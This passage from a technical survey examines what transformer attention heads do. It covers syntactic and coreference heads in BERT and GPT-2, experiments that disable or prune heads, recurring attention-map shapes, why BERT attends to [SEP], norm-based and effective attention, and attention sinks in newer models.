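These scores have another weakness, which more data would not fix. The accuracy for direct objects is computed only over words that are direct objects, so a head that linked every noun to the nearest verb could score well, and the label "direct-object head" would be misleading. The label can also be too broad, since *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) reports that a single head often covers only part of a relation. For example, one head in layer 7 links objects to nearby verbs, and another in layer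 3 links them to verbs further away. The study therefore averages several heads to cover the full relation.

Htut and colleagues also built a complete tree from each head's map by choosing the set of links with the largest total weight. Although they supplied the correct root word, the trees were only slightly better than a chain in which each word links to its neighbour. They concluded that some BERT heads track particular grammatical relations, but no single head parses whole sentences.

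Some evidence also counts against specialist heads. The 2020 survey *A Primer in BERTology* describes a study of subject-verb agreement and of words like "herself", which must match an earlier noun. BERT's attention weights in that study were close to uniform, although they varied somewhat with distracting nouns.

### Neighbouring words in GPT-2

Picking winners is not the only way to compare attention with grammar. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, computed how much of each head's total attention in GPT-2 small connects words that depend on each other:

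$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\, d_{ij}(x)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here *x* runs over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and $d_{ij}(x)$ is 1 if tokens *i* and *j* are in a dependency relation and 0 otherwise. The calculation excludes the "null" attention to the first token of each sentence, which makes up 57% of the total attention.

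Alignment was highest in layers 2 to 4 (numbered from 0 to 11), which Vig and Belinkov call the middle layers. They note that this agrees with probing studies. In the first layers, many heads attend by position, for instance to the current token, which can't depend on itself. In the deepest layers, attention covers longer distances, and some heads have very specific targets. One links a comma to the place name before it, which probably helps GPT-2 predict the state or country that comes next.

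Nearby words are much more likely than distant ones to be grammatically related, so a head can get a high alignment score just by attending to words close by. In this text, adjacent words depend on each other 42% of the time, compared with 7% for words five places apart and 2% for words ten places apart. Across all heads, alignment fell as the average distance of attention rose, with a correlation of -0.73. Layers 2 to 4 had the shortest average distances.

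Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has the highest alignment with grammar of any head in the model, 0.42, but it only attends to the previous token. Vig and Belinkov also measured how much a head's weights change from text to text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this head scored 0.004. Its alignment equals the 42% chance that two neighbouring words are related, so the score is not evidence that the head follows grammar. The fixed-offset baseline would have shown this, because a head that always picks the previous word can't beat the rule "pick the previous word". Vig and Belinkov's baseline for the layers was the share of all word pairs that are related, which doesn't correct for distance.

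The results for parts of speech are harder to explain by adjacency. One head in layer 9 gives 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with 21% for the average head. The five heads that attend most to determiners are all in the first four layers, and the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three.

### Coreference, and all the heads together

Position helps much less with coreference, since a pronoun can stand far from the noun it refers to. Clark and colleagues took documents in which annotators had marked the expressions that refer to the same thing, and cut them to 128 tokens. For each head, they checked how often the main word of an expression attended most to the main word of an earlier expression that referred to the same thing. Head 5-4 was right 65% of the time. Picking the nearest earlier expression was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the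 same main word was right 52% of the time. A rule-based system that also checked number, gender and person reached 69%.

Head 5-4 did comparatively well on expressions based on ordinary nouns, scoring 58% against 60% for the rules and 40% for matching the main word. Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms, which simple word matching misses. A neural system built for coreference had scored 83%, but it was tested on full documents and found the expressions differently. Head 5-4 is again the best of 144, so luck may have helped its score, but luck would not explain a rise from 27% to 65%.

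To estimate how much grammar all the maps contain together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on them, leaving BERT itself unchanged. The simplest version gives each head two weights, one for each direction of attention, and computes the probability that word *i* is the parent of word *j*:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

Here *k* runs over the heads, and training on annotated sentences sets the 288 numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$. This probe found the right parent for 61% of words. A second version also receives word vectors from GloVe, an older system that assigns each word one fixed vector, and uses them to set each head's weight. For "the" and "cat", it can give more weight to the determiner head 8-11. This version reached 77%.

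A small network given the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention maps, scored 58%, only slightly below the 61% from attention alone. The second probe scored 77% with maps from the trained BERT, but just 30% with maps from a BERT that had trained word and position vectors and random weights everywhere else. The word vectors therefore can't account for the 77%, and the trained maps must contribute a great deal.

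But the probe learned from annotated sentences how to combine the heads, and BERT may never combine them that way. Clark and colleagues say they want to "understand information learned by the models" rather than explain predictions. They would count a head that has learned a syntactic relation as an important finding even if a model doesn't always use it for a particular task.

### Does grammar depend on these heads?

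Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT from scratch and applied the best-head test during training. Attention to grammatical partners appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model improved on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Guessing scores 0.5. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found the same order in GPT-style models.

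To test whether learning grammar depends on attention between grammatically linked words or merely follows it, Chen and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on such attention. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 0.67 on BLiMP, against 0.74 for ordinary ones. This is decent evidence that such attention helps a model acquire grammar, but the penalty also made the models worse at predicting masked words and lowered their average on a set of general language tasks from 0.74 to 0.69. Models rewarded for grammatical attention still scored 0.74 on BLiMP. Among ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point, those with more grammatical attention were not better at grammar.

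Chen and colleagues intervened during training because they distrust experiments on finished models. If a model fails after someone removes a head, it may have relied on that head, or the removal itself may have disrupted the rest of the network. A head that mattered early in training could also be no longer useful, but so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does harm.

The existence of grammatical heads in newer models is no longer very controversial. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025), an overview, describes them as well documented. It is less clear whether the models need these heads, and the answer seems to depend on how researchers choose them.

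Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, chose heads by their effect on the output. They used pairs of sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there, but the second needs an object such as "her". They copied one head's output from the model's run on one sentence into its run on the other and measured how much the prediction changed. In Pythia 1B, a GPT-style model with a billion parameters, three heads stood out across seven constructions of this kind, including questions and relative clauses. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models from Google had similar small groups of heads.

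Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the outputs of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5. Accuracy rose with the factor on most of the relevant BLiMP tests where it was not already close to the maximum. Reducing the heads' output to 80% is much milder than removing them, but the result ties them to grammatical judgements. Accuracy also rose on tests of subject-verb agreement with other words between the subject and verb, so the heads may serve a more general purpose. Using the same method, Kumon and Yanaka found no shared group of heads for words like "any" and "ever", which need a context such as a negation or a question.

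Another experiment of this kind concerns word order in translation. French puts "green" after "car", while Dutch puts it before. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) has Llama 3 8B translate "I saw the green car" into French, up to the point where the next word should be "voiture" (car). It then copies in internal vectors from a translation of "I saw the red chair" into Dutch. With vectors from layer 14, the most probable next word became "verte" (green), so the model had switched to Dutch word order while keeping the French language and the original meaning. Copying single heads from that layer also favoured the Dutch order without favouring Dutch words. In mGPT, a smaller multilingual model, the most order-sensitive head also responded to the language.

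Other experiments found less dependence on particular heads. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) describes an experiment that set the output of one head at a time to zero while a model transformed the syntax of sentences. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was indispensable. The feed-forward networks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on English. A few heads in these models took over most of the attention to words like "the" and "of". Blocking all attention to and from such words lowered BLiMP scores, but the size of the drop varied between training runs.

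Picking heads from their attention maps can mislead, and the clearest warning is in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026). In it, Maka, Semerci and colleagues studied translations that depend on an earlier sentence, such as the choice of a German pronoun for "it". In EuroLLM 1.7B, a European model that can translate, one head attends strongly from the position of the German pronoun to the English pronoun it translates, so on a map it looks responsible for the choice. But when they forced this attention down to 1%, accuracy did not fall significantly. The same happened with a second head, tested on auxiliary verbs. They had picked both heads because raising the attention did not help either, so the two may not be typical. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads do the same work. Forcing a different head to put 99%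 of its attention on the relevant earlier word raised accuracy on German pronouns from 83.1% to 86.1%.

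## Five recurring attention patterns, and what happens when heads are disabled

A head can look important on an attention map and still be dispensable, as Maka and colleagues found in a translation model. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues had already found this in BERT-base in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019). They sorted the model's attention maps by shape, picked out heads that seemed to track meaning, and then disabled heads to see whether BERT got worse. Its scores often stayed the same, and on every task, disabling certain heads improved them.

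### Five shapes

Kovaleva and colleagues inspected attention maps by hand, found the same few patterns in many heads and on many tasks, and sorted them into five classes. In *The Geometry of BERT*, Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025) later calculated how such patterns would affect a head's output if they were perfectly sharp. Their BERT model classifies coronavirus variants from RNA sequences, but the arithmetic is the same for any text.

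| Shape | What produces it | Output of an ideal head |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical: dark columns | Most tokens attend to [CLS] or [SEP] | Every token receives the same value vector |
| Diagonal: a slanting line | Each token attends to the one before or after it | Each token receives its neighbour's value vector |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of the two | A blend of the two |
| Block: dark squares | The input has two sentences, and tokens attend within their own | Each token receives the average of its sentence |
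| Heterogeneous: no fixed shape | Depends on the input | Depends on the input |

Kovaleva and colleagues expected some of the vertical stripes to mark nouns, verbs or negations, but almost all of them marked [CLS] and [SEP], and it took other experiments to find out why. After BERT had been trained for a task, a few heads did give more attention to nouns or negations, but these weights were tiny compared with those on the special tokens. The researchers therefore attribute the stripes to BERT's original training. They attribute the diagonals to it too, because neighbouring words help to predict a masked one.

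To count how often each pattern appeared, the researchers labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them. The maps came from copies of BERT that they had trained further on seven language tasks, including judging film reviews, recognising paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier's F1 score was 0.86. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of each class that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers then ran the classifier on the maps for up to 1,000 examples per task.

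The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% on MRPC, a set of possible paraphrases from news articles, to 61% on QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. Kovaleva and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the share of heads that could carry linguistic structure "beyond adjacency and separator tokens". It is only an upper bound because the class includes everything that doesn't fit the other patterns, so it would contain heads that scatter their attention for no useful purpose as well as heads that link verbs to distant subjects.

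The bound also doesn't cover grammatical relations between neighbouring words. Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, but the candidates had diagonal maps, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the attention reflected grammar or only adjacency. Clark and colleagues distinguished the two for at least some relations by comparing each head with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed offset. Some heads in the diagonal class may therefore link words by grammar, even though the shape of their maps doesn't show it.

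### Two heads for semantic frames

Kovaleva and colleagues next looked for heads that track meaning. They used FrameNet, a database of sentences in which annotators have marked the roles in a situation, or "frame". The word "sell", for example, evokes a commercial transaction, whose roles include a buyer, a seller and goods. The researchers kept only short sentences, because these are less likely to contain a second frame, and dropped those in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart. That left 473 sentences.

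For each head, the researchers took the largest attention weight between the linked words in each sentence and averaged it over all sentences. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both heads give "he" a large weight in the row for "agitated".

Kovaleva and colleagues call this limited evidence, and it is rather thin. They point out that both averages exceed the 99th percentile for all heads, but if that percentile is calculated from the 144 averages, the top one or two exceed it by definition. They also made no comparison with a head that always attends at some fixed distance. But the maps did at least suggest a role for two particular heads, which the researchers could then test.

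### Setting every weight to 1/L

To disable a head, Kovaleva and colleagues replaced all its attention weights with the same number. For an input of *L* tokens, the head's output for token *i* becomes

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{1}{L}\, v_j$$

In the earlier example of "the key rusted", the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 would all become 0.333. The head still passes on the average of all the value vectors, but it can no longer weight some tokens more than others. Bonino and colleagues call a uniform map like this a "closed gate". This can be a large change for a head that had put nearly all its weight on [SEP], because it now adds an average of the whole text to every token.

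Disabling either of the two frame heads did not lower accuracy on any of the seven tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that BERT does not rely on this semantic information once trained for these tasks. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the tasks may not require the information, or other heads may also supply it.

Disabling one of the other heads could raise the score, with gains ranging from 0.1 points on the sentence-similarity task STS-B to 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and on RTE, a small dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, disabling a random head improved the score on average. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points. On two larger tasks, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points.

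The gain of 3.2 points amounts to about nine of the 277 sentence pairs in RTE's validation set, and the first layer was the best of 12 candidates on those same pairs. This is decent evidence that BERT can do without the first layer's learned attention on RTE, but weak evidence that it performs better without it.

Performance on both STS-B and RTE did depend on two heads, one in the second layer and one in the fourth. This time, Kovaleva and colleagues started from the effect on the score and looked at the maps afterwards. On a random set of inputs, both heads gave large weights to words that occur in both sentences. Comparing two sentences word by word is a sensible way to judge similarity, and it often works for RTE too, but it would fail on a pair like "The tenant replaced the doorknob" and "The tenant never replaced the doorknob". Kovaleva and colleagues found no comparable explanation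 for the heads that mattered on other tasks.

### How many heads a model can lose

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads more completely, by setting a head's whole output to zero. They tested an English-French translation model whose encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, has 96 heads. Only eight of the 96 removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The most harmful removal lowered the score by about half a point.

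In a BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reducing any one layer to its single best head lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 points, which was not statistically significant. An exception was the translation model's last layer of attention from the French output to the English source, where keeping only one head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU.

To remove heads from the whole model at once, Michel and colleagues needed a quick estimate of each head's importance. They multiplied the head's output by a number $\xi_h$, normally 1, and measured how strongly the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a small change in that number:

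$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The average is taken over many inputs *x*, and the absolute value keeps helpful and harmful effects from cancelling. When heads were removed in order from the lowest score up, performance dropped sharply only after about 40% of BERT's heads and 20% of the translation model's were gone. So almost any single head can be removed without much harm, but removing most of them together causes a sharp drop.

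In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita and colleagues removed far more heads than Michel and colleagues did. They put an adjustable gate on each head's output and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-Russian model lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. The further training probably accounts for much of the difference, since it let the remaining heads adapt. When few heads were left, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well.

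The heads that survived longest had roles visible on a map. Some attended to the next or previous token, some to a grammatical partner, and one in the first layer to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 heads left, the model still had all of these roles, so in this case visual inspection did pick out useful heads. But some of the most useful attended to neighbouring words, which would make their maps diagonal, and a reader who looked only at the heterogeneous maps would have missed them.

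Spare heads may still be useful during training. When Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with only as many heads as the pruned models had kept, the new models scored up to 0.5 BLEU lower than the pruned ones. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which heads must detect hidden features. After training, the model needs only about one head per feature, and pruning the rest has little effect on performance.

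### Which of BERT's heads survive

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) checked whether the heads BERT needs are the ones with potentially meaningful maps. They trained BERT-base on nine tasks, five times each, with different random starting values in the output layer. They then pruned heads and feed-forward networks for as long as the model kept 90% of its score. To classify the maps, they trained an image classifier on 400 maps that Kovaleva and colleagues had labelled.

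Whether a head survived all five runs had almost no correlation (0.015) with whether its map was heterogeneous. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the test with norm-based analysis, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, and found a correlation of 0.025. Vertical and block maps were more common among the surviving heads than among all 144.

The heads that survived pruning varied across the five runs. Agreement between runs was only 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the order in which they were pruned was partly arbitrary. The share of heads that remained also depended on whether other parts of BERT were pruned. It was 22% when Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, but 49% when they pruned feed-forward networks too. They caution that linguistic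 information may be encoded in combinations of heads, which a test of single heads would miss.

### Shapes in newer models

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, trace the shapes in Llama and Qwen models back to the queries and keys. These models encode position by rotating vectors. Leaving out the scaling, the score between token *t* and an earlier token *j* is

$$s_{tj} = q_t^\top R_{t-j}\, k_j$$

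where $R_{t-j}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Suppose the queries barely change from one token to the next, and the score comes mostly from a part of the vectors that rotates slowly. Each row of the map then resembles the one above it, which produces vertical stripes. If the keys are also similar along the text, the score depends mainly on distance, and the map has diagonals. If the queries change abruptly, the map is irregular. Vig's distance-sensitive head in GPT-2, whose queries were nearly constant, fits this account well, although GPT-2 encodes position differently.

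Yang and colleagues link irregular maps to retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from anywhere in a long text. They added query similarity to an existing method for choosing which layers to delete, so that it chose layers with regular patterns first. With 28% of Llama 3.1 8B pruned, the model averaged 59.1% on four tests, compared with 53.5% using the existing method alone. Irregular maps were a sign of usefulness here, unlike in BERT. But this experiment deleted whole layers of a different kind of model, so both results may be right.

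The shape of a head's attention pattern is fairly stable. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) assigns one of nine geometric shapes to every head in GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. For more than 90% of heads, the most common label stayed the same when the passages grew from 128 to 512 tokens. But the same shape can have different causes. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trains image classifiers on attention maps from Pythia models to detect memorised text. In those maps, vertical bars correspond to line breaks, and some diagonals correspond to passages that approximately repeat.

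In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on 72 million attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. They looked for patterns in the data without a preset list of shapes, and found square patterns that they had not seen described before. These patterns disappeared when the input was random tokens. From the patterns alone, a classifier predicted whether StarCoder2's next token was correct with 55 to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing.

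Katzy and colleagues then zeroed the heads most informative for this classifier. Zeroing a few raised accuracy by up to 13.6 points, but zeroing several hundred made every correct answer wrong. The gain is a net 271 answers out of 2,000. They had chosen half of those 2,000 because the model originally got them wrong, so the gain doesn't carry over directly to ordinary use.

### When other heads make up for the loss

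If a model performs as well without a head, the head may be useless, or another head may do the same job, as "awful" and "dreadful" did for each other in the toy classifier. Later parts of a model can also compensate for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is knocked out, another increases its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to calculate this compensation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the final score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

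*Copy Suppression* (2023) studies GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must supply the right name, and finds two ways other heads compensate when the main heads are disabled. Backup heads attend more to the name and raise its score, and heads that normally lower its score attend to it less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that heads already oppose one another in the undamaged model, so what looks like repair can result from the opposing heads having less to counteract.

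Removing heads one at a time can miss effects that appear when they are removed as a group. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models answer questions about images that conflict with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the learned answer. Of the answers that changed when all 21 were removed, 85.5% did not change when any single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so redundancy has to be measured for each model. By this standard, the test of BERT's two frame heads was incomplete, because Kovaleva and colleagues report disabling each of them but not both together with other candidates.

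Disabling several heads at once can also have no effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks the 324 heads of Geneformer, a BERT-style model of gene activity, by how well their attention maps match known links between genes. Giving the top five or top ten heads uniform attention had no effect on predicting what happens when a gene is disturbed.

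*Causal Head Gating* (2025) fits gates for all heads together, so no group has to be chosen in advance. It does this twice, once with a pressure to close the gates and once with a pressure to keep them open. A head that stays open both times is "facilitating", one that closes both times is "interfering", and one that follows the pressure is "irrelevant". The last label can mislead when two heads can replace each other, because the method may keep one open and label the other irrelevant. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same three roles to correct errors that a model makes with high confidence.

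Accuracy can also hide an effect. In Qwen-VL and the other image models, removing one head often weakened the model's preference for an answer without changing the answer. Huang (2026) makes the same point in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* using GPT-2 small, which scored 99.5% on a word-copying task and 0% on an arithmetic task. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, so Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer instead. Kovaleva and colleagues reported accuracy for the frame heads, so they could have missed a drop in BERT's confidence when those heads were disabled.

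Huang also found a mistake in an existing program for removing heads. It zeroed part of the layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so it never removed an individual head. The corrected program produced an almost unrelated ranking of the heads' importance, with none of the same heads in the top five. Removing one of the new top five lowered the log-probability on the copying task by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a randomly chosen head. The evidence that these five heads are specific to copying is weaker. On average, removing one of them hurt copying more than arithmetic, but random sets of five heads showed a difference at least as large 7.8% of the time, and 27.4% of the time in a larger rerun.

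## Why BERT attends so much to separator tokens

The vertical stripes that Kovaleva and colleagues found at [CLS] and [SEP] account for a lot of BERT's attention. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each made up of two paragraphs with a [SEP] after each paragraph. Over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. Most passages had 128 tokens, so the two [SEP] tokens would get about 1.6% of the attention if every token got an equal share.

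Many heads attend to [CLS] instead in earlier layers, and to full stops and commas in the deepest layers. Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT may treat these tokens differently because [CLS] and [SEP] are in every input and training never masks them, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". A second version of BERT, trained on lowercase text, showed a similar pattern, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run.

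### A summary of the text, or nothing

One explanation is that [SEP] holds a summary of the paragraph. Some heads would collect information there, and heads in later layers would read it. A dark column under [SEP] would then mean that the words are receiving information about the whole paragraph.

The other explanation is that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply to the current word. Its weights have to sum to 1, so a head that links objects to their verbs must put its weight somewhere even when the current word is "the". Clark and colleagues call this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing, and they think this explanation is more likely.

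[SEP] gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This is strong evidence that it doesn't store a summary of the paragraph, because a token that did should spread its attention over the whole paragraph. [SEP] could still pick up a little from the text over several layers.

Specialised heads also behave as the no-op explanation predicts. In head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, most words that are not nouns attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues base this on inspecting attention maps and give no counts.

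They also computed how fast BERT's error in predicting masked words changes when a single attention weight changes. From layer 5 on, which is where attention to [SEP] becomes high, these gradients are very small for [SEP]. The formula for a head's output shows what could make them small. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

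The gradient for an attention weight is a dot product with the value vector of the token that receives the attention. It can be small because that vector is short, because it points in a direction that doesn't affect the error, or because the head's output hardly matters. Only the first two reasons would be specific to [SEP], and the gradients alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

### Measuring what each token adds

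Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the vectors themselves. After a head has added up its weighted value vectors, the layer multiplies the sum by a matrix $W^O$. Multiplying each value vector by the matrix first and adding afterwards gives the same result, so the head's output for token *i* is

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W^O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W^O$$

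The output is now a sum with one term per token, each an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times a transformed vector $f(x_j)$. Norm-based analysis takes the length of each term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, as the token's contribution. This equals the weight times the length of $f(x_j)$, because the weight is never negative.

In the earlier example, "rusted" gave [SEP] a weight of 0.665. Suppose the transformed vectors of the three tokens have lengths of 0.2, 2 and 3:

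| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| "key" | 0.245 | 2 | 0.490 |
| "the" | 0.090 | 3 | 0.270 |

[SEP] gets the most attention but contributes the least, so a heatmap of the attention weights would be darkest at [SEP], while a heatmap of the contributions would be darkest at "key".

The lengths in this example are invented, but real ones also vary. Kobayashi and colleagues measured them on 992 passages prepared by Clark and colleagues. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of the mean length, and in the most uneven head the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. [SEP], [CLS], full stops and commas had large weights but generally small contributions.

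The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was -0.69 for [SEP], -0.34 for [CLS], -0.25 for full stops and commas, and -0.06 for all other tokens. A correlation of -1 would mean that a larger weight always went with a shorter vector. So where BERT attends most to [SEP], the vector it collects there tends to be short. This supports the no-op explanation and is hard to reconcile with the idea that [SEP] holds a summary that other tokens rely on.

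BERT also reduces the influence of common words by tending to give them shorter vectors, which attention maps don't show. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent in BERT's training text and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. The contrast was slightly smaller without special tokens and punctuation, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.28.

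They also trained a transformer to translate German into English and extracted word alignments from it. Alignments based on vector lengths were closer to a human reference than those based on attention weights alone. This makes the lengths more plausible but no more faithful. It also suggests that some of the noise in earlier alignments came from ignoring the vectors.

### Effective attention

Another approach keeps the weights but removes the part that cannot affect the head's output. Suppose three tokens have value vectors with just one entry each: 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2.0, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The two maps look different, but the rest of the model receives the same output from this head in both cases.

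Value vectors in BERT-base have 64 entries. Whenever a text has more than 64 tokens, there are changes to the weights that leave a head's output exactly the same. Brunner and colleagues pointed this out in 2020 and proposed splitting the table of weights *A* into two perpendicular parts:

$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel} V = 0, \qquad A V = A^{\perp} V$$

The second part, $A^{\perp}$, is the effective attention. In the three-token example, both sets of weights have an effective attention of 0.143, 0.286 and 0.429. These numbers don't sum to 1, and in other cases effective weights can be negative or larger than 1, so they can't be read as proportions.

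Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, trained BERT on five language tasks and compared its ordinary and effective attention maps. On the sentence-pair task RTE, the share of vertical patterns fell from 27.9% in ordinary maps to 11.5% in effective ones, while the share of block patterns rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. For film reviews, the vertical share fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. The image classifier that labelled these patterns may be less reliable on effective maps, because Kovaleva and colleagues had trained it on ordinary ones.

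In the last layer, [SEP] no longer dominated the row for [CLS] on any task except film reviews. Attention to [CLS] did not shrink, although Kobayashi and colleagues had found that [CLS] contributes little. The results may differ partly because Sun and Marasović trained their models on specific tasks, most of which involve classifying a text from its [CLS] vector, while Kobayashi and colleagues used BERT as released.

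Effective attention also removes only attention that has exactly no effect on the output. A token whose value vector is zero gets an effective weight of 0, but a token with a very short value vector may keep most of its weight. In "the key rusted", which has far fewer than 64 tokens, the weight on [SEP] would almost certainly stay at 0.665. Norm-based analysis handles this case better and takes less computation.

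### What the length of a vector leaves out

A vector's length doesn't show its direction. In the example, the contributions of "key" and "the" have lengths of 0.490 and 0.270. Their sum has a length of 0.760 if the two vectors point the same way, but only 0.220 if they point in opposite directions. A head can therefore add almost nothing even when several of its tokens have sizeable contributions.

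Cancellation is less of a concern when one token gets nearly all the attention. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a limit for this case. If a token *s* gets a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

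For example, suppose a head gives [SEP] 95% of its attention, the longest vector has length 3, and the head's output has length at most 0.1. The vector of [SEP] can then be no longer than about 0.26. If a head attends this strongly to one token and its output is still close to zero, that token's vector must be short.

A length is also measured within one layer. Later layers may respond strongly to a short vector and ignore a long one.

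Removing a token that contributes little can still change a head's output a lot, because the attention it received goes to the other tokens. If "rusted" can no longer attend to [SEP], the other two weights must sum to 1, so "key" rises from 0.245 to 0.731 and "the" from 0.090 to 0.269. Their contributions become 1.462 and 0.807, about three times what they were.

### Attention sinks in newer models

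Engineers saw something very similar when they tried to save memory in chatbots. A GPT-style model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes more memory as a conversation grows. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that keeping only the most recent keys and values ruins the model's output as soon as the first tokens drop out.

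They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when given only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when given the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly mattered.

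Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation is similar to the no-op explanation for [SEP]. Because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, any attention it doesn't need must still go to some token. The first token is a convenient place for it in a GPT-style model because every later token can attend to it. The "null" attention that Vig had seen in GPT-2 is the same pattern.

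Sinks are very common in large models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. Such heads made up 46% of the total in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

They also describe a head in Gemma 7B that works much like BERT's head 8-10. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token at the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head changes a token's vector substantially after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise.

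Sinks aren't always on the first token. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds them on language tags and punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that write a text by refining all of it over several steps. The sinks in these models often move from one step to the next, and blocking attention to them does little harm.

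### What causes sinks

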